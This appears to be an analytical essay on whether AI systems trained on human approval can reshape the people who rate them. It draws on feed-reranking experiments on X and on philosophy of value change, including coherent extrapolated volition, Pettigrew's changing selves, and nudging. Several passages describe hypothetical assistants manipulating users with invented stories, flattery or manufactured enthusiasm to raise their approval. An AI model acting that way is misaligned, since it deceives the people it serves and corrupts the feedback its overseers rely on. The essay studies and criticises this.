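*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a shorter experiment that changed which posts people saw in X's ranked feed. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 participants installed a browser extension. A language model scored each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that had at least four. After three days without changes, the extension moved flagged posts down one group's feeds and added them to another's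 for seven days. *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer flagged posts ended 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more ended 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues equate each effect with about three years of the national trend in partisan hostility. The intervals are wide, and the researchers took the final measurement just after the experiment, so it can't show whether the changes lasted.

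### Whether the changed users reacted differently

Piccardi and colleagues also measured behaviour that platforms learn from, and found no significant effect on likes, reshares or time spent on X. Participants who saw more flagged posts liked 5.46 per cent of what they saw, compared with 4.48 per cent in their control group, and reshared 1.07 per cent, compared with 0.52 per cent. Piccardi and colleagues think any real effect would be small. But differences of this size would matter to a platform, and the experiment was too small to show whether they were real.

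Even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret, because the groups were reacting to different posts. A user may like more posts because her opinions have changed or because the feed now contains more posts that she would have liked anyway. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to show both groups some of the same posts and compare the reactions, much as Zhang and colleagues had people rate the same research idea twice.

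Gauthier and colleagues have stronger evidence that a system changed its users' feedback, since X uses the accounts people follow to choose what to show them next. Among users whom the researchers had switched to the ranked feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was later 9 percentage points higher, a rise of 60 per cent. The system affected which accounts these users followed, which in turn affected what they saw. The estimate comes from a subsample of at most 599 people.

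The order of events is less clear. People may have followed the activists because their views had already moved, or the activists' posts may have moved their views later. Only the first case is feedback from a changed judge, though the second could lead to such feedback later. The chronological feed also just shows what the followed accounts post, without learning from the follows. Nobody outside X observed whether the new follows altered the ranking algorithm.

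### No complete loop so far

The table marks the evidence for each link.

| Case | System changed people | Changed people gave different feedback | Feedback changed the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Not measured | Not measured | Yes, by OpenAI's account |
| GPT-4o withdrawal, 2025 | Attachment plausible, no baseline | Protests, but no earlier ratings to compare | OpenAI restored the model without retraining it |
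| Claude conversations, 2024–25 | Some signs, no baseline | Not tracked for individuals | Not shown |
| Facebook and Instagram feeds, 2020 | No change in attitudes found | Not shown | Not tested |
| X feed switched on, 2023 | Yes | New follows, but the order is unclear | Each user's own feed only |
| X posts reranked, 2024 | Yes | No significant change found | Not tested |

No case shows all three links for a system that retrains on its judges' approval. The 2023 experiment on X comes closest, but only within individual users' feeds. The chat records that Qiu and colleagues searched for lock-in don't show all three links either.

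Combining the evidence of influence from X with the evidence of retraining from GPT-4o would show that each link in the loop is possible, but not that the links connect strongly enough to matter. Suppose that making an assistant one point more lenient makes its users 0.2 points more lenient, that half of this change appears in their ratings, and that retraining passes half of that on to the assistant. One trip around the loop then adds 0.05 points, and all later trips together add less than 0.003, so the loop hardly amplifies the original change. For a change to keep growing, the three strengths multiplied together would have to be at least 1, and nobody has measured all three for any deployed system.

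Developers could use their existing A/B tests to measure whether a model changes the people who judge it. OpenAI's tests give different models to different users and record their ratings. At the end of a test, the company could show both groups the same replies to the same moral questions. If users of the new model rated the replies differently, the model would have changed its judges and their feedback. OpenAI could then train a separate reward model on each group's ratings and compare the resulting assistants. If the assistants differed by more than chance would explain, the change in feedback would have changed them too.

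## Whether a change in approval is a change in what is right

Suppose an A/B test found that a new assistant had changed its users' moral views. In January, 40 per cent of them thought that a mother may read her teenage son's messages, and by December 60 per cent did. The developer then knows that approval has changed, but whether the assistant's permissive advice has become right is a philosophical question. Both obvious answers cause trouble for a system that learns from approval.

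One answer is that "right" means whatever the judges now approve of. On this view, the advice was wrong in January and right by December, because giving it changed what the judges approved of. An assistant that can change the standard it is judged by in this way would fail to meet it only if it failed to persuade the judges.

The other answer is that right and wrong don't depend on what anyone approves of. If so, the surveys that record norm drift show only that opinion changes, and morality could still be a fixed decision problem. But approval is then only evidence about what is right, and the agent can tamper with that evidence. Even if a fixed moral reward function exists, the approval reward isn't that function.

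### If moral truth stays the same

Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho describe ethical realism as the view that moral truths exist independently of anyone's opinions. The best argument for it is that majorities can be morally mistaken. Majorities in many societies once accepted slavery, and most people today would say it was wrong even then. That judgment requires a standard that doesn't change with opinion. Realism also fits how people experience changing their minds, since they usually think they have corrected an error.

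A realist can still accept that the right act depends on circumstances. If every parent at the son's school openly checks their children's phones, he has less reason to expect privacy, and reading his messages betrays less trust. Reading them may then become permissible, even though the principle that one shouldn't betray reasonable expectations stays the same. So an assistant that changes what families expect can change which acts are right, even if it can't change the principles.

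The strength of approval as evidence depends on what produced it. Suppose an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, and judges approve of 80 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. Their approval then raises the probability that the answer is right from 50 to 73 per cent. Now suppose the assistant wins over nine in ten of the judges who would have disapproved, whether or not the answer is right. Judges then approve of 98 per cent of right answers and 93 per cent of wrong ones. The overall approval rate rises from 55 to 95.5 per cent, but approval now raises the probability that the answer is right only from 50 to 51 per cent.

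Moral realism doesn't give the developer a better way to tell what is right. If the public of 1973 and the public of 2012 disagree about same-sex relations, a realist can infer that at least one of them is mistaken, but not which one. The realist has to settle that by moral argument, and people will judge the argument.

### Right for a community at a time

A relativist holds that an act is right only relative to some group's norms, much as it is legal only relative to a jurisdiction. She doesn't have to explain how people detect moral facts, or why thoughtful people in different societies have disagreed about them for so long. On her view, norm drift changes what is right, and the publics of 1973 and 2012 needn't contradict each other.

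Under relativism, whether the assistant can vindicate its own advice depends on which norms apply. If they are the norms in force when the assistant spoke, advice that was wrong in January stays wrong, however many people the assistant later persuades. Similarly, a law passed in December doesn't usually make an act from January legal. The January advice becomes right in retrospect only if the relevant norms are those in force when people judge it. But even if the norms at the time of speaking apply, the assistant can give the same advice again in December, when the norms it helped to create support it.

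The relativist also has to say which community counts. The mother may belong to a strict church, her son to a circle of friends who share their passwords, and both to a country where opinion is divided. A developer who pools ratings from all users has chosen the users who submit ratings as the community, probably without thinking of this as a moral decision.

She could add that norms don't count if manipulation produced them. But schools, advertising and conquest have all shaped the norms of real communities, so she would need a way to tell acceptable causes from unacceptable ones. If she bases it on the community's own norms about persuasion, the assistant may be able to change those too. If she bases it on anything else, she gives up the idea that the community's norms are the final standard.

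### Approval under good conditions

Constructivists and ideal-observer theorists take a middle position. Constructivists typically identify moral truth with the outcome of a suitable procedure of reasoning. Ideal-observer theories identify the right act with the one that a fully informed and impartial observer would approve of. On either view, a judge can be wrong because she is misinformed, tired or flattered. Flattery can change her verdict without changing the one she would give under good conditions. Neither view requires moral facts that are independent of all possible judgement, so both seem to answer both halves of the dilemma.

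The difficulty is in choosing the conditions. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* points out that philosophers who explain moral facts by our responses rarely count all our actual responses, and instead privilege some. Critics ask what justifies this. It makes sense to check a watch's batteries because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading made it noon, a flat battery couldn't make the reading wrong. Someone who insists on calm and well-informed judges therefore seems to assume that there is already a truth for them to detect, which is the realist's position.

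A constructivist can reply that people themselves want these conditions. The mother doesn't want a false belief to decide how she treats her son, so correcting the belief serves an aim she already has. This is a good answer, but it makes the conditions depend on people's current attitudes. If an assistant taught its users to trust confident verdicts and distrust long reflection, they might choose different conditions.

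In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Carlsmith examines the view that a person should value what an idealised version of her would value. He writes that this has been something like his best guess about the nature of ethics, but he finds problems of circularity, indeterminacy and passivity. In his view, a person cannot forever aim to approximate the self she would become under ideal conditions, and often has to create herself here and now. The Cambridge philosopher Alex Horne argues that idealisation produces too many ideal selves to give definite guidance, and concludes that the actual self is completely free to choose which of them has authority. That freedom is less reassuring for someone who has relied on a persuasive assistant for a year, because the assistant has influenced the self that chooses.

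### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes a version of idealised approval as the aim of a superintelligent AI. He starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for A, but his "volition" is for B, since he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

Coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to all of humanity. The AI would work out what people would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agree. A strong, consistent preference held by 10 per cent of people could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent, so agreement isn't decided by majority vote. Arbital's later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment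 target)*, describes the extrapolated people as existing humans who knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it could and had better self-control.

Yudkowsky meant this to avoid lock-in. He expects that some ordinary practice of today will horrify later generations as slavery horrifies us. His candidates are keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. The extrapolation should go far enough to find such practices now.

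The proposal protects people against simple deception. Persuading Fred that the diamond is in box A changes what he asks for but not his volition. Similarly, an assistant that falsely tells the mother that most parents read their children's messages does not change her volition, because the extrapolated mother knows the truth.

It works less well when the result depends on how the extrapolation proceeds. Let the mother's view run from 0 (she may not read the messages) to 1 (she may), starting at 0.5. Suppose a good argument about privacy moves her halfway from her current view to 0, and a good argument about safety moves her halfway to 1. She ends up knowing the same things whichever argument she hears first, but she reaches different conclusions. If she hears about privacy first, she moves to 0.25 and then 0.625, and concludes that she may read the messages. If she hears about safety first,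 she moves to 0.75 and then 0.375, and concludes that she may not.

Yudkowsky's term for this is "spread", the unpredictability of an extrapolated volition. When spread is large, he wants the AI to leave options open and wait for people to decide. That is cautious, but waiting doesn't help the mother, who needs an answer tonight.

Tampering with her starting view also affects the result, though less as the extrapolation gets longer. If an assistant had already moved her to 0.9, the two results would be 0.725 and 0.475, each 0.1 higher than before. Each further argument halves that difference, so after ten arguments in all it is about 0.0004. By then her verdict depends almost entirely on which arguments came last, and the designer determined that by choosing the sequence.

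Yudkowsky admits that the programmers choose the starting point. To remedy this, he proposes using the first version to work out what method of extrapolation people would want, and then replacing it with that method. This would let humanity correct a designer's mistakes, provided the first version is good enough to detect them. If the first version always puts safety arguments last, the people it extrapolates may well approve of a method that does the same.

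*Time to think about ASI constitutions* objects that the proposal makes strong assumptions about convergence, is vague about implementation, and could produce a result that looks alien or undesirable to us. The last objection is weaker than the others, because our own values would have looked alien to many slaveholders. The vagueness is a bigger problem for anyone building an assistant today. Nobody can observe extrapolated approval, so a developer would have to estimate it from actual people's judgements, which the system can influence.

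Yudkowsky himself recommends a much more modest approach for people helping a friend. They shouldn't extrapolate the friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at extrapolation and too eager to interfere in others' lives "for their own good".

### Past and future selves

Philosophers have also studied how one person's values change over a lifetime. Most of this work concerns what is good for the person choosing, so applying it to moral norms extends it beyond its original subject, but both cases raise the question of which values to use when deciding.

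Carroll and colleagues introduce the question with Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a more serious case, in which a young Russian nobleman expects to inherit land and wants to give it to the peasants, but fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks her to, and in middle age he does ask. If she thinks she made the promise to the young man, the older one may be unable to release her from it.

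Parfit also discusses someone who long wanted to be a poet and then changed his mind. Few people think he should write poems now to satisfy a wish he no longer has. The nobleman's past wish seems to matter more, perhaps because it expressed a moral ideal and he took steps to protect it. An assistant that always obeyed the latest request would side with the older nobleman, but always obeying the first request would hold people to ambitions they had outgrown.

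One test is whether the change reverses itself. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes a person who wants to spend five minutes on social media. Once he has logged on, he wants to stay for half an hour, and afterwards he wishes he had stopped after five minutes. Most people side with the earlier self, since the later preference is brief and he soon rejects it. If Alice regrets the fast food every time, the assistant has a reason to hold her to her first instruction. But the effects of manipulation can last as long as those of education, so a change's persistence doesn't show that it was legitimate.

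In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul focuses on changes that don't reverse. Becoming a parent can change what a person cares about most, and she can't fully know beforehand what it will be like, so her present preferences are a poor guide to how she will value the life she is choosing. Tomašev and colleagues use Paul's work to argue against AI systems that anchor people to their current values, because such systems might keep people from these experiences.

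Current values may themselves be suspect. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discusses adaptive preferences, which form when people stop wanting what they can't have. This often happens through a process they neither choose nor notice, and Elster distinguishes it from deliberately shaping one's own desires. A user whose assistant never disagrees with her might stop wanting frank advice in the same way, and her high ratings would then be poor evidence that she is better off without it. People who have grown used to an unjust custom may approve of it for the same reason, so approval can mislead even where no AI system has influenced it.

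### A weighted average and how to exploit it

*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) proposes that a person's present self should decide on behalf of all her selves. Under this proposal, the present self should score each possible life by a weighted average of the values that her past, present and future selves would place on it.

His example is Aneri, who has to choose whether to become a police officer or a conservation officer. She currently prefers conservation, which leaves a little more room for self-direction. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, and police work would probably make her care more about conformity.

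| Aneri | Value of police career | Value of conservation career |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 3 | 5 |
| Later, as a police officer | 10 | 1 |
| Later, as a conservation officer | 3 | 5 |

If she ignores her past selves and gives her present self a weight of *w*, the police career scores 3*w* + 10(1 − *w*). The conservation career scores 5 at both times, so its average is 5 whatever the weights. She should join the police if *w* is below 5/7, or about 71 per cent, and choose conservation if *w* is higher.

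This is a reasonable way to settle a conflict between selves if the figures are fixed, but an agent that can influence the future self can change them. Suppose Aneri protects her present values by setting *w* at 90 per cent. The police career then wins if her future self values it at more than 23. At 99 per cent, it wins if her future self values it at more than 203. A recruiter's assistant that could produce enough enthusiasm could therefore make the police career win at any weight below 100 per cent, and it would be the right choice according to the formula.

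The agent can also rely on how many selves prefer an option instead of how strongly they prefer it. If each of Aneri's forty working years counts as a separate self with equal weight, only the first year's self prefers conservation. The police career then wins if the other thirty-nine value police work at just 5.05.

Pettigrew allows the present self to give no weight to a self whose values she finds morally abhorrent, and less weight to one she barely recognises. This would stop an agent from justifying its actions by turning people into fanatics who approve of them. But the present self decides which values count as abhorrent, so a slaveholder could use the same exemption to ignore the abolitionist he might become.

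Putting every self on a common scale would limit the agent in another way. The zero-one rule, which the book discusses, gives each self's worst option 0 and best option 1, so extra enthusiasm doesn't raise an option's score. Under this rule the police career scores 0 for the present Aneri and 1 for the future police officer, an average of 1 − *w*. Conservation scores 1 throughout, so it wins at every positive *w*. The rule stops the recruiter, but in a two-way choice like this one it also rules out every change that the present self opposes, including changes for the better.

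### Teaching and manipulation

If no formula can separate good changes from bad ones by their results, it may help to look at how they came about. Suppose the mother begins the year convinced that reading her son's messages is wrong and ends it convinced that it is acceptable. This same change could happen in two ways. The assistant could have accurately described the dangers online and the harm that surveillance can do to trust, and answered her objections. Or it could have frightened her with invented stories and praised her as a caring mother whenever she leaned towards looking.

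*Endorsement afterwards* is the test that the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed for nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options. A nudge passes if the person would be glad of it afterwards, given full information and time to reflect. The test may rule out the invented stories, because the mother could change her mind if she learned they were false. It does not rule them out if her new conviction no longer depends on them. An influence passes more easily the more thoroughly it changes someone's values. Pettigrew gives the example of a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make a man adopt a child. He comes to love the child so much that he is glad of the campaign even after learning how it worked.

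The result of *endorsement beforehand* depends on what the person is asked to endorse. In January, the mother would say that she doesn't want to become someone who reads her son's messages, so the test would rule out changing her mind by honest argument as well as by manipulation. But she may well agree to hear the best case on each side, even if it might change her mind, and she would surely refuse the invented stories. The test therefore works better when it asks people whether they consent to the method. Even then, the people who most need to hear an argument may refuse to listen, and others may ask an assistant to tell them only what they already believe.

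Requiring endorsement both before and after the change isn't enough either. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, imagines a man who values parenthood at 128 and a child-free life at 120. If he adopts, these values fall to 12 and 8. He prefers parenthood before and after, so a nudge towards adoption passes this test, but it leaves him with a life he values at 12 when he could have had one he valued at 120. The nudge would also pass ParetoUD, since that rule too compares the options separately from each outlook.

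Pettigrew solves this by applying the test to the weighted averages. With three quarters of the weight on the present self, parenthood scores 99 in this case, below 120, and the nudge fails the test. In another case, a man now values parenthood at 8 and a child-free life at 12, but would value parenthood at 128 if he became a parent. Parenthood then scores 38 against 12, and the government may nudge him towards a life he doesn't currently want. This brings back the weakness in Aneri's case, because a persuader who can make converts happy enough will pass the test.

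*Change through reasons the person can assess* is the test that best separates the two versions. In the first, the mother could check the facts, weigh the considerations and raise objections. In the second, the assistant's method worked only while she didn't examine it. The test also allows an honest teacher to change a pupil's values without the pupil having agreed to the conclusion.

The test has to cover omissions, because an assistant could tell the mother only true things and still mislead her by leaving out everything on one side. Much legitimate influence isn't argument. She might change her mind after watching a friend trust her own son, though she can still ask how that family is getting on and whether hers is similar. The hardest case is an argument she can't evaluate because the assistant reasons far better than she does. She then has to rely on the assistant's trustworthiness,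 which she can judge only from its record or from other people's checks.

Often there is no earlier opinion to override, because the mother has never thought about the question. Pettigrew considers it acceptable to guide people towards aims they would have chosen if they had thought about the matter, but he objects when a government gives undecided people aims of its own. Families, friends and the media all help shape a person's values, but he thinks it is wrong for an actor with great power over people to do so. Pettigrew is writing mainly about governments, but the same concern applies to a company whose assistant gives millions of undecided people the same verdict.

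### Moral reformers

Human reformers also change the people who judge them. Abolitionists, suffragists and campaigners for gay rights all set out to change what hostile publics approved of. If inducing such a shift is wrong in itself, they did wrong. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting some social processes may be morally necessary, and a machine that prevented all influence on values would have hindered that resistance.

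A ban on any further influence would favor today's norms over new ones by protecting them from challenge. Yet today's norms are themselves the product of earlier persuasion and pressure, and some of the approval for them may be adaptive in Elster's sense. The objection therefore defeats the claim that an assistant should never change anyone's moral views.

Past moral reform doesn't justify an assistant that changes moral norms in pursuit of approval. A campaigner for gay rights who adjusted her message to please the American public of 1973 would have stopped campaigning. Reformers like the gay rights campaigners begin with a conviction and accept disapproval for it, while training on approval strengthens whatever people already reward. A system that planned far enough ahead might accept early disapproval, but it would do so for any norm that later brought higher ratings, whether or not there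 was a good argument for it.

Some reformers have relied more on shocking images, boycotts or sentimental novels than on argument. Some of their campaigns would fail a strict test that requires persuaders to give reasons people can assess. One defence is that these reformers acted in public, where opponents could reply and other campaigners could compete with them. An AI assistant speaks to each user privately, where opponents can't hear what it says. That is a reason to hold it to a stricter standard than a public campaigner.

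A developer could let the assistant present unpopular arguments honestly, and use something like the path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues so that it gets no reward when users come to agree. Someone would still have to choose the arguments, and including only those that current users find respectable would favour present norms almost as much as a ban would.
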